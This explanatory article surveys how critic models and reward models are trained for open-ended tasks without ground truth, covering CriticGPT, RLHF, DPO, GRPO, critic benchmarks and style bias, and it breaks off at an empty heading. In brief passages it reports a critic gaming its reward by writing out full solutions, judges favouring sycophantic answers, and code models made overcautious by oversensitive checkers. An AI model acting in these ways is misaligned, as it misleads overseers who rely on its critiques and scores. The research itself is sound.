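# Training critic models for open-ended tasks without ground truth

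## Critic models and tasks without a reference answer

A critic model is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it, then writes a critique that names specific flaws in the answer, often alongside quoted passages. Developers use critiques to help people judge what other models write and to help those models revise their work. Training a critic is easier when an external check, such as an answer key in mathematics, can settle whether an answer is right. Essays, research reports, advice and much everyday code have no such check, so developers need another way to tell good critiques from bad ones.

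An example from *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows the difficulty. A user asks for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the opened file, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the path begins with "/safedir". This looks right and works on the obvious inputs, but the function also opens "/safedir_old/passwords.txt", which begins with the same characters. A symbolic link (a file that points to another one) inside the safe directory can also lead outside it. These flaws are serious if the user wanted the restriction for security.

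One critique of this function might correctly explain the problem with similar directory names, but also say that the function should close the file before returning it, which is false because the user asked for an open file. Another might ask for a docstring and a clearer variable name, which are valid but minor complaints. McAleese and colleagues describe this choice in general terms, between a partly incorrect critique that is arguably more useful and one that has no explicit errors but misses the serious problem.

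Most people who knew the security flaw was real would pick the critique that points it out. Training requires many thousands of such choices, usually made without that knowledge. A test suite would help only if its author had thought to try a similarly named directory, and by then the author would already have found the bug. Training therefore needs some other basis for rewarding the more useful critique.

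### Critics, discriminators, reward models and judges

The actor is the model that writes the answer, and in some methods it also revises the answer after reading the critique. A rater is a person paid to score or compare answers or critiques. A judge is a language model used for the same task.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that learn from written feedback, reports that one model typically plays both actor and critic under different prompts, but that dedicated critics consistently do better. One of its examples is CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues trained at OpenAI and tested mainly on code with known bugs. This is good evidence for training a separate critic, though it comes from a setting where the researchers already knew what the critic should find.

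Several other models read much the same input as a critic and produce something different. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Reads | Produces | On the file-path function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | task, answer | a critique | "The check also admits /safedir_old." |
| Discriminator | task, answer | flawed or not, often as a probability | flawed, 0.8 |
| Reward model | task, finished text | a score | −1.3 |
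| Value function | task, text so far | the reward it expects from that point on | 0.4 halfway through |

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between a critic and a discriminator. In one example, the task is to summarize the setting of a story about a king who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. The answer describes a medieval kingdom. A discriminator only flags the answer as flawed. The critique points out that the answer should mention the video game, so an actor can fix the omission and a rater can check for it.

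Saunders and colleagues also trained their models to judge whether a critique is valid and helpful, given the task and the answer. A perfect model of this kind would solve the whole problem, but it has to learn from labels, and the people who supply them must decide for themselves which critiques are valid.

A reward model learns to score texts from preference data, which records which of two or more texts a rater or judge preferred. A judge can also supply scores. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge assesses an answer and reduces its assessment to a single number for the training algorithm, and the rest of its text goes unused. A critic model's intended output is the written assessment itself.

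The value function causes the most confusion, because reinforcement learning has long called it a "critic." *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, as an "actor-critic" method, and the sample code in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) labels the value function's estimates as the critic's predictions. A value function estimates, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how much reward is still to come. The algorithm uses this estimate as a baseline for measuring whether a text did better or worse than expected. A value function has little in common with a critic model, since it doesn't write text or identify flaws.

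### The training problem

Write x for the task, y for the actor's answer and c for the critique. In the notation of Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, π stands for the actor and κ for the critic, so κ(c | x, y) is the probability that the critic writes c when it reads x and y. Training looks for the critic that earns the highest average reward:

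maximize E[ r(x, y, c) ] over κ, where π writes y given x, and κ writes c given x and y.

The algorithms for maximizing r, the function that turns a critique into a number, are standard. The hard part is designing r. When ground truth exists (an independent fact of the matter, such as an answer key), r can use it. Otherwise, r must be based on something else, and the optimizer will increase r whether or not it tracks the quality of critiques.

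In mathematics and code, the reward r can use ground truth in two ways. First, an answer key or a set of unit tests shows whether the answer y is correct, so a critic that reports a fatal error in a correct answer loses reward. Second, the same key or tests can check the actor's revised answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak critic comments on a stronger model's answers, the stronger model revises each answer using the critique, and a critique stays in the training set only if the revised answer is correct.

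Even when a task has a reference answer, it can be used to grade answers but not critiques. A capable actor may correct itself after reading a vague or irrelevant critique, so *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* also checks whether the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. Another failure appears in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), whose method trains critics from task outcomes without reference critiques. On self-contained tasks that a model can solve in one pass, the critic can learn to write out the complete solution for the other model to copy, which earns the reward without providing a critique. Ground truth therefore doesn't guarantee good critiques, but it does establish whether the final answer was right, however fluent the text is.

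Open-ended tasks have no reference answer. Many different answers to the same request are acceptable, and their quality has several dimensions. Kim and colleagues give the examples of a text that reads smoothly but leaves things out, and one that rests on solid sources but is badly arranged. When a critic reports a flaw in an essay, there is no answer key to confirm it, and when the actor revises the essay, no test can show that the new version is better. Advice can be even harder to evaluate. If a critic objects that some advice on paying off a loan early leaves out repayment charges, how serious the omission is depends on the user's contract, which the task may never mention.

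Real-world code falls somewhere in between. Some of it comes with evidence of success, such as a merge, but most doesn't. In the real-use data for *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026), only 6% of segments had a label for whether the project merged the code, and 4% had one for how much of the code survived. Even a merge only shows that somebody accepted the code, which doesn't prove that the code is correct.

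### Learning a reward from preferences

Human preference is the standard replacement for a missing reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) dropped the usual assumption that the environment supplies a reward signal. Instead, a human overseer compared pairs of short segments of an agent's behavior, and the agent's task was to behave in ways the human preferred.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to a language model that follows instructions of many kinds. Their procedure has three steps:

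1. Raters write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Raters rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm (here PPO) adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train a model on raters' comparisons of answers. Raters preferred this model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, so preferences can teach a model a great deal without reference answers. To train a critic by RLHF, developers have raters compare critiques instead of answers, and CriticGPT's training followed this pattern.

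The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which for two critiques a and b of the same answer reads

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. A lead of 1 raises it to about 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the data.

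The formula has no term for truth. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. Likewise, a rater comparing two critiques that both invent problems will still prefer one, and the reward model will learn to score it higher.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that RLHF normally uses: maximize the reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for texts like those it learned from. The best possible critic under this objective gives each critique a probability proportional to κ_ref(c | x, y) · exp(r(x, y, c)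 / β), where κ_ref is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y, c) = β log [ κ(c | x, y) / κ_ref(c | x, y) ] + a term that is the same for every critique of y.

Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the critic alone:

−log σ( β log [ κ(a | x, y) / κ_ref(a | x, y) ] − β log [ κ(b | x, y) / κ_ref(b | x, y) ] ),

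where a is the preferred critique and b the rejected one. Minimizing the loss makes a more probable relative to b, and the push is strongest on pairs that the critic currently ranks the wrong way round.

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, works from numerical rewards. PPO trains a value function alongside the main model, typically another model of comparable size. GRPO does without it. For one answer, the critic writes a group of G critiques, each critique receives a reward, and the advantage of critique i is

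A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and the size of each update is limited. For example, if four critiques have rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the best critique gets an advantage of about 1.4, the worst gets about −1.4, and the middle two get zero.

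The division also makes advantages larger when rewards barely vary, an effect Lambert notes for groups in which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With rewards of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the last critique receives an advantage of about 1.7, more than the clear winner got in the previous example. A lone success may deserve that much weight when an answer key sets the rewards, but a gap of 0.1 on a judge's ten-point scale may well be noise, and GRPO will train on it just as strongly.

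### Four difficulties and four substitutes

DPO and GRPO both take the preferences or rewards as given. The obvious way to get them is to collect ordinary answers from an actor, let a critic comment on them, and ask raters which critique is better. This plan relies on an assumption that Saunders and colleagues state openly, that evaluating a critique is simpler than evaluating the answer itself, as verifying a bug is easier than finding one. McAleese and colleagues, who wanted a method for long and open-ended tasks without a ground-truth reward, list four difficulties with training on unmodified answers:

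- Style affects which critiques raters prefer, so preference rates may overstate how good a critic is.
- Raters may struggle to validate a critique that makes obscure claims.
- Raters may struggle to spot important problems that a critique leaves out.
- Many answers contain no severe flaw, which makes them less useful for improving a critic.

Researchers have proposed four main substitutes for the missing ground truth, and each bases r(x, y, c) on something easier to measure than the quality of a critique. With planted errors, a person or a model inserts a flaw into an answer so that raters can see which critiques identify it. Revision-based rewards depend on whether the actor's answer improves after it reads the critique. A critic can also end its critique with a verdict, such as a score or a choice between two answers, and receive a reward when the verdict agrees with a label that developers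 already trust. Rubrics and outside checks break the judgment into smaller parts. A rubric lists criteria for one task that a judge can assess separately, and a validator, a tool or model outside the critic, tests one claim or criterion at a time.

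## What makes a critique good

A critique can be true, important, complete, specific, understandable to its reader and useful for revision, and it can easily have some of these properties without the others. Saunders and colleagues published random samples of their model's critiques with raters' labels, and one sample shows this. The model was asked to report what a news article says about measures against the coronavirus. Its summary describes a convention center being turned into a field hospital and the arrival of the Navy hospital ship Mercy. It then wrongly claims that the city was using the ship to move people away from hotspots, and ends with a rise in hate crimes, which isn't a measure against the virus.

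Most of the critiques below come from that sample. The "complete" one is invented, and the "understandable" one is the researchers' example of a critique too broad to accept.

| Property | A critique that has it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| True | "The response contains a lot of unnecessary information." | Specificity: the reader must guess which sentences to cut |
| Important | The article never claims that the ship moved people away from hotspots. | Completeness: it leaves out the irrelevant ending |
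| Complete | A list with both flaws and a dozen quibbles about commas | Importance: most of the list is trivial |
| Specific | "The Navy ship Mercy is irrelevant to the question" | Truth: a hospital ship is arguably one of the measures, and the rater rejected this critique |
| Understandable | "This answer could be better" | Usefulness for revision: the actor has nothing to act on |
| Useful for revision | "Rephrase the first sentence to show what the city is working towards." | Understandability: the reader can't tell what is wrong with the sentence |

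Completeness is the hardest of these to judge, because it depends on flaws that the critique doesn't mention.

A single label doesn't capture these differences. In another sample, all five critiques of a summary about human rights policy concern one misspelled word, "principals" for "principles", and the rater marked three of them as helpful. The critiques are true and specific, and an actor could apply them quickly, but none of them addresses whether the summary answers the question.

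### Learning to critique by imitation

The 2022 work of Saunders and colleagues was the first full treatment of critique writing as something to train and measure. They divided it into four tasks:

- **Critiqueability:** say whether an answer contains any flaw. This is the discriminator's job.
- **Critique:** describe a flaw in the answer.
- **Helpfulness:** say whether a given critique is valid and helpful.
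- **Refinement:** write a better answer, either after reading a critique (conditional refinement) or without one (direct refinement).

One model learned to imitate people on all four and on the underlying task, which was to write summaries about a particular topic in a passage. Raters critiqued the model's summaries, describing one flaw per critique as specifically as possible and grading its severity from minor to critical. The training data for these summaries included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 helpfulness labels. Because the training used no reward, it did little to push the model toward critiques that a rater would never have written.

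To test whether the critiques helped people, the researchers asked raters to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Raters who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. On model-written summaries, the share in which raters found any flaw rose from 54% to 78% with critiques, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but raters also reported more major and critical ones.

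Raters who list more complaints may not have found more real flaws, because they may simply have accepted plausible suggestions. The researchers therefore included summaries that other raters had written to be misleading, each with a deliberately hidden flaw. Raters found that flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without it. This is much better evidence than the number of complaints, because the summaries' writers knew what the raters should find. The writers also checked the new critiques, and judged 71% of the assisted ones and 73% of the unassisted ones valid.

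The results for refinement were less clear. Conditional refinement appeared to beat direct refinement only when the researchers generated several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. Writing several direct refinements and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well with a similar amount of computation, so producing a valid critique is not always the most efficient way to improve an answer.

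Critiques may be no easier to judge than answers. Raters agreed with each other about 75% of the time when they ranked critiques, which was no better than when they ranked answers. The answers were summaries that were fairly easy to evaluate, so critiques could still be easier to judge on harder tasks, but this result is not evidence that they are.

### Recognizing a flaw and explaining it

A model might be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by comparing three ways of getting an answer from the same model:

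1. **Generator (G):** take one answer at random.
2. **Discriminator (D):** write two answers and keep the one that the model considers less likely to be flawed.
3. **Critique (C):** write two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less severe criticism wins.

Raters then compare the chosen answers with ordinary ones. G scores 0.5 by definition, and D and C can score at most 0.75, because the ordinary answer is one of the two the selector chose from. Half the time it is the chosen answer itself, which counts as a tie, and a perfect selector wins the other half.

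The differences between the scores are the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. If the discrimination score (D) were 0.65 and the critique score (C) were 0.60, the gap between them would be 0.05. A positive gap here means the model picks better answers by its own private judgment than a person picks with help from its written critiques.

For summaries, this gap was positive and stayed about the same as models got larger. The researchers took this to mean that even large models have relevant knowledge they don't express in critiques, where a person could check it.

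Another possible explanation, which the researchers point out, is that a discriminator might recognize the style of a rater whose summaries tend to be poor, without detecting a specific flaw that a critique could describe. The comparison favors critiques in one respect, because a person filters out the false ones. The gap was negative on two artificial tasks with known answers, six-digit addition and reading comprehension.

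McAleese and colleagues later found evidence against treating a discriminator as the upper limit of what a model knows. They trained discriminators to predict whether code contained a planted bug, then looked at the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of these cases. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator isn't enough to extract what a model knows.

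The 54% comes from cases selected because the discriminator failed on them, so it doesn't show that critics are better overall. Any second method that fails on somewhat different cases would look good on this sample. The result does show that a low discriminator score is a poor reason to stop looking for flaws, and that a small measured gap wouldn't prove that a critic reports everything it could.

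### Rating the properties separately

McAleese and colleagues replaced the single helpfulness label with six ratings. Raters saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated each from 1 to 7.

| What raters judged | 1 means | 7 means | Main property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bug | definitely missed | definitely included | Completeness, for one flaw |
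| Other clear and severe problems | some missing | all mentioned | Completeness |
| At least one nitpick | no | yes | Importance |
| At least one hallucinated problem | no | yes | Truth |
| Concision | very wordy | very concise | Understandability, in part |
| Overall quality | worst of the group | best of the group | All of them |

A nitpick is a true but unimportant complaint, and a hallucinated problem is a flaw that the answer doesn't have. Specificity has no row because the format places each comment after a quoted passage from the code. Usefulness for revision has no row either and can only affect the overall rating.

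The reward model learned to predict only the overall ranking. The instructions told raters to favor critiques that are accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoid nitpicks, but each rater had to decide how to weigh nitpicks against finding a serious bug. The separate ratings show a critic's weaknesses during evaluation, but the reward used to train it combines these qualities into one score.

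Raters agreed most about whether a critique included the known bug. Language model judges also seem to be more reliable on this kind of question. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested two ways of using them to evaluate code review comments. Their agreement with people was 0.67 to 0.73 when they decided whether a comment identified a known defect, and 0.55 to 0.60 when they gave a general quality score.

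### Why longer critiques catch more and invent more

Each additional comment is another chance to mention a real flaw and another chance to make one up. Suppose that every comment independently has a 30% chance of catching a particular bug and a 15% chance of being false. With n comments,

P(bug caught) = 1 − 0.7^n and P(at least one false comment) = 1 − 0.85^n.

A critique with two comments catches the bug 51% of the time and includes a false claim 28% of the time. With five comments, these figures rise to 83% and 56%. Real critics probably face a worse tradeoff, since they are likely to raise the clearest problems first and make weaker points in later comments.

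McAleese and colleagues observed throughout their project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that models that caught more bugs also hallucinated more often. They compare this trade-off to the one between precision (the share of reported problems that are real) and recall (the share of real problems that the critic reports).

A published CriticGPT sample shows how hard it can be for a reader to spot a hallucinated bug. CriticGPT warns that some encryption code imports a library under the wrong name and discards a tag that protects the message from alteration. The two comments sound equally expert. According to the caption, at least one of the critique's comments is a hallucinated bug, but the caption doesn't identify which.

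### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT cautious. On bugs that people had already found in ordinary ChatGPT answers, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT itself. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that produces longer critiques without retraining the model:

1. Start a critique with the symbols that open a quotation from the answer. This forces the critic to pick a passage (a "highlight") and comment on it. Sample 4 continuations.
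2. Score all 4 with the reward model and keep the best 2.
3. Remove the end marker from both, along with any final paragraph that has no highlight. Open a new quotation and sample 4 continuations of each, which gives 8 new critiques.
4. Score these, keep the best 2 and continue in the same way until there have been 4 rounds of sampling.
5. Choose the final critique from the candidates of all rounds.

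The first round produces 4 candidates and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 28. The winner is the candidate with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights.

In an invented example, a short critique has 2 highlights and a reward-model score of 1.2, and a long one has 5 highlights and a score of 0.6.

| Length modifier | Short critique | Long critique | Choice |
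|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | Short |
| 0.2 | 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 | Long |

The three extra comments lower the score by 0.6, or 0.2 each, so the long critique ranks higher when the modifier is above 0.2. The modifier is effectively the drop in score a developer will accept for one more comment.

The researchers tried four values for the length bonus, which gave CriticGPT an average of 2, 3, 4 or 5 highlights. They normally used the value that gave 4. Each value strikes a different balance between making critiques comprehensive and avoiding false or trivial comments. The bonus is the same whether a comment is true or false, so the method relies on the reward model to reject made-up problems. When they applied the same search to ChatGPT, its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high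 precision.

People who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better balance than any setting of the model alone, partly because they often deleted its comments. It is still unknown which balance produces the best training data. Finding out would require collecting data and training separately for each setting, which the researchers considered too expensive.

### Benchmarks for critics

Benchmarks differ mainly in the standard they use to judge critiques. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses reference critiques, which GPT-4 drafted and human experts revised. It covers nine kinds of task, including translation, chat, mathematics and code, and tests four abilities: criticizing one answer, comparing two, correcting an answer, and judging another model's critique. A GPT-4 judge scores each new critique from 1 to 10 against the reference, which is fixed at a score of 8.

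GPT-4's ratings of critiques correlated better with human scores when it had a reference (0.66) than when it did not (0.47). The average correlation for people was 0.79. However, a reference can be incomplete, and a judge that relies on it may undervalue a critique that finds something new. Lan and colleagues found that critiques of single answers most often failed by missing errors or by giving poor suggestions or none. Good answers were also harder to critique than bad ones, because nearly half of their errors were subtle, compared with 9% in low-quality answers.

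*RealCritic* (2025) scores a critique by the correction it leads to, because a critic can reach the right verdict with a poor explanation. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides expert-annotated solutions, some with flaws and some without, to test whether models can verify them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark that plants errors in scientific papers and measures how many a reviewer finds. That benchmark can't measure precision, because a comment on an unaltered passage might be wrong or might identify a real mistake in the original paper.

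Code review benchmarks have tried to measure both how well a reviewer catches real bugs and how much noise it produces. For *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 manually verified code changes that each introduced a known bug into an open-source project. A judge classified every review comment as a hit on the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise. They compared a single review with having the model look again for missed bugs and revise its comments.

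| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Useful comments | Useful comments per noise comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single review | 27.0% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, repeated review | 32.8% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, single review | 18.4% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
| GPT-5-mini, repeated review | 27.6% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

This looks like the trade-off McAleese and colleagues found, but it didn't appear in the follow-up. In Pereira, Sinha and colleagues' *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), repeated review improved both bug detection and the share of useful comments for all four models tested. The follow-up averaged the verdicts of three judges where the first study had used one, so part of the difference may come from the measurement. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), by contrast, a second review pass had lower precision than a single pass (21.0% against 26.2%) and lower recall (22.7% against 28.3%), with about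 the same number of findings. More comments usually raise recall somewhat, but more reviewing effort doesn't have a consistent effect.

A critic can have low precision even when most of its comments are useful. The first CR-Bench study counted a comment as correct only if it identified the one known bug, so valid warnings about other problems lowered precision. GPT-5.2's single review had a precision of only 3.6%, although the judge considered 83.6% of its comments useful. A high share of useful comments can also mislead, because the critic may still miss most bugs. In the follow-up, 78.0% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The best systems found about a third. They used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

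### What deployed reviewers choose

OpenAI chose precision for the code reviewer in Codex, its coding system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers stop using a noisy reviewer, so they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for trust. In their account, a comment is worth making when this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

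Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If the bug would waste only 10 minutes, the chance must be above 75%. A critic should therefore report possible severe flaws even when it is fairly unsure, and mention small ones only when it is confident. Even a correct comment about style can take more time to read than it saves.

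Developers can change the balance between catching problems and avoiding false alarms by telling the critic how much to report, from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. Better information can improve both at once. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

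OpenAI reports that programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its reviewer's comments. This is encouraging for a tool in daily use, but OpenAI is evaluating its own product, and the figure doesn't account for bugs that the reviewer missed. Programmers may also accept a harmless suggestion without checking whether the problem was real.

Other tools balance precision and recall differently. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own system with Claude Code on 1,505 reference comments. Its system discards comments that the code change directly contradicts, and reaches 25–38% precision and 12–20% recall. Claude Code with Claude 4.6 Opus or Qwen3.7-Max has higher recall, at 23–29%, but only 7–8% precision. With Claude 4.8 Opus, it has 16% precision and 13% recall, so the underlying model can change the balance as much as the tool does.

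The right balance also depends on who reads the critique. Trębacz and colleagues prefer high recall for automated checks when training a code-writing model, where no developer loses time to a false alarm and the checker can have extra information about the task. They warn against using the same checker for training and for reviewing code for developers. A code-writing model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive checker may become overly cautious or write in a stylized way, making its code harder for people to review.

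## Style bias in preference data

Style bias is the effect of length, formatting, tone or confidence on a preference, apart from the quality of the content. Style and quality are often correlated, presumably because writers who take care over one tend to take care over the other. The two are then confounded in preference data, since we can't tell from a vote alone whether a text won on style or quality. A reward model trained on many such votes can therefore learn to reward style.

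*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two answers to the question of why leaves change color in autumn. One opens with "Sure!", uses bold text and several paragraphs, and attributes the colors to an invented "autumn hormone". The other correctly explains in two sentences that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap gives the false answer only a 0.504 probability of being preferred, but a developer who labels training pairs by score would still record it as the winner.

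### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

A style term makes the problem explicit. Let q be the quality of a text's content, s a measure of its style, and w the weight that a rater or judge gives to style:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( q(a) − q(b) + w · [s(a) − s(b)] ).

Suppose a polished answer contains an error and has quality q = 1.0 and style s = 3, while a plain, correct answer has q = 1.8 and s = 1. On quality alone, the polished answer would win with probability σ(−0.8), or 31%. If the style weight w is 0.6, its style advantage adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which raises the probability to σ(0.4), or 60%.

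A developer sees only the votes and has to estimate q and w from them. If the better text in every recorded pair leads by 1 in quality and by 1 in style, and wins 73% of the time, the votes imply a combined lead of 1, which could come entirely from quality, entirely from style, or half from each. All three explanations fit equally well, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart. That requires pairs in which the better text has the weaker style.

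Pairs in which the shorter answer won seem to be harder to learn from. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained preference models on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, using users' votes as the preference. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% on pairs where the shorter one had. Accuracy on the longer-answer pairs then stayed about the same, and most of the later improvement came from the shorter-answer pairs.

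### Where good writing ends and style bias begins

A preference for clear writing isn't a bias. If a list helps a reader follow instructions, the answer with the list is better. The natural test for style bias is to change the style while keeping the content fixed. If the preference changes, style affected it, but someone still has to judge whether it should have, based on what the reader gains from the change.

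The effect of length is difficult to judge because an answer often has to be longer to be complete. For example, advice on paying off a loan early gets longer when it covers repayment charges, and it should be preferred for covering them. Cutting it to the length of the other answer would remove that information along with the extra words. A fairer test shortens the longer answer while keeping all its points, or pads the shorter one without adding new points.

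*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) proposes how an unbiased reward model should rank responses to questions it can answer. A direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. Hedging should therefore never raise the score of a correct answer but should raise the score of a wrong one, so no single weight on hedging can be right in both cases.

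None of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested followed this order. All of them favored direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy in picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". These questions had known answers, but on open-ended tasks a hedge can be part of the content. In the advice about the loan, for example, "this depends on your contract" may be the most accurate sentence.

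### Controlling for style with regression

Wang and colleagues use a method called style control, which they adapt from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. It counts four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For each feature, the style difference between two answers is

(count in a − count in b) / (count in a + count in b),

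which the researchers then normalize. An answer of 900 tokens against one of 300 gives 600 / 1,200 = 0.5. A logistic regression then predicts the votes from the difference in reward-model scores and the four style differences together. Its style coefficients estimate how much each feature sways the votes once the reward model's scores are taken into account. Every reward model under comparison gets the same help from these terms, so the differences that remain between them should mostly concern content.

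Wang and colleagues used this method to compare three sources of preference labels. Style control barely changed the results on labels from trained experts who followed guidelines and checked each other's work, but it changed them substantially on Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 labels. This suggests that careful labeling reduces style bias, while replacing a crowd with a language model does not.

Style control adjusts only for features that someone has counted, so the influence of a confident tone or needless jargon remains. It also can't distinguish padding from useful detail when both make an answer longer. In the example above, regression might attribute the whole 1.2 to style and correct the polished answer's chance of winning from 60% to 31%. If half of the 1.2 actually came from a useful point that the quality score had missed, the right figure would be σ(−0.2), or 45%, and the correction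 would penalize the answer for being more complete. Regression also can't show whether the voters were right about the content.

### How strongly style affects reward models and judges

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured style bias with counterfactual pairs, which are two answers that differ mainly in one feature. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewrites formed the pair, so changes caused by rewriting itself cancel out. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared their majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three language model judges.

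The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On vagueness and jargon, they did worse than chance. The judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

People liked lists about as much as reward models did, and the disagreement was only about 15%. Without that comparison, lists would look like the worst bias, because reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time.

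Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, the answer with the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. The researchers conclude that reward models can turn a slight tendency in the data into a strong one.

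The pairs don't isolate style perfectly. In one published example, the "longer" version of an answer about exercise adds jogging, a daily duration of 30 minutes and an effect on cortisol, so a judge that picks it may be choosing the answer with more information. All four reward models were also trained on the same data collection, so the findings about them are less general than they would be for four models trained on different data.

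Efforts to remove a reward model's preference for long answers can create a bias against them. Fein and colleagues gave their five reward models three answers to each of several school math problems: a correct answer averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a padded correct one averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, padded or not. An older model did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against a preference for length, did worse because they penalized the padding enough to favor wrong answers.

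Fein and colleagues also found that rewards vary with which language model's writing a text resembles. For each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, they measured how predictable 4,800 answers were to that model relative to the others. This "familiarity" correlated with the reward for every reward model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Some of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality, since the analysis didn't control for quality and some models write better answers. Still, a developer who trains a critic with a reward model from the same family could see scores rise because the critic's phrasing is familiar.

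Scale partly reduces style bias. As Wang and colleagues increased the training data and scaled their models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the models' choices became less correlated with length and formatting, though the correlations stayed higher than in the human votes. The larger models were also better at spotting deliberately flawed answers, but extra training data did not improve predictions of people's or GPT-4's subjective preferences, even with style control.

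### Correcting a biased reward model

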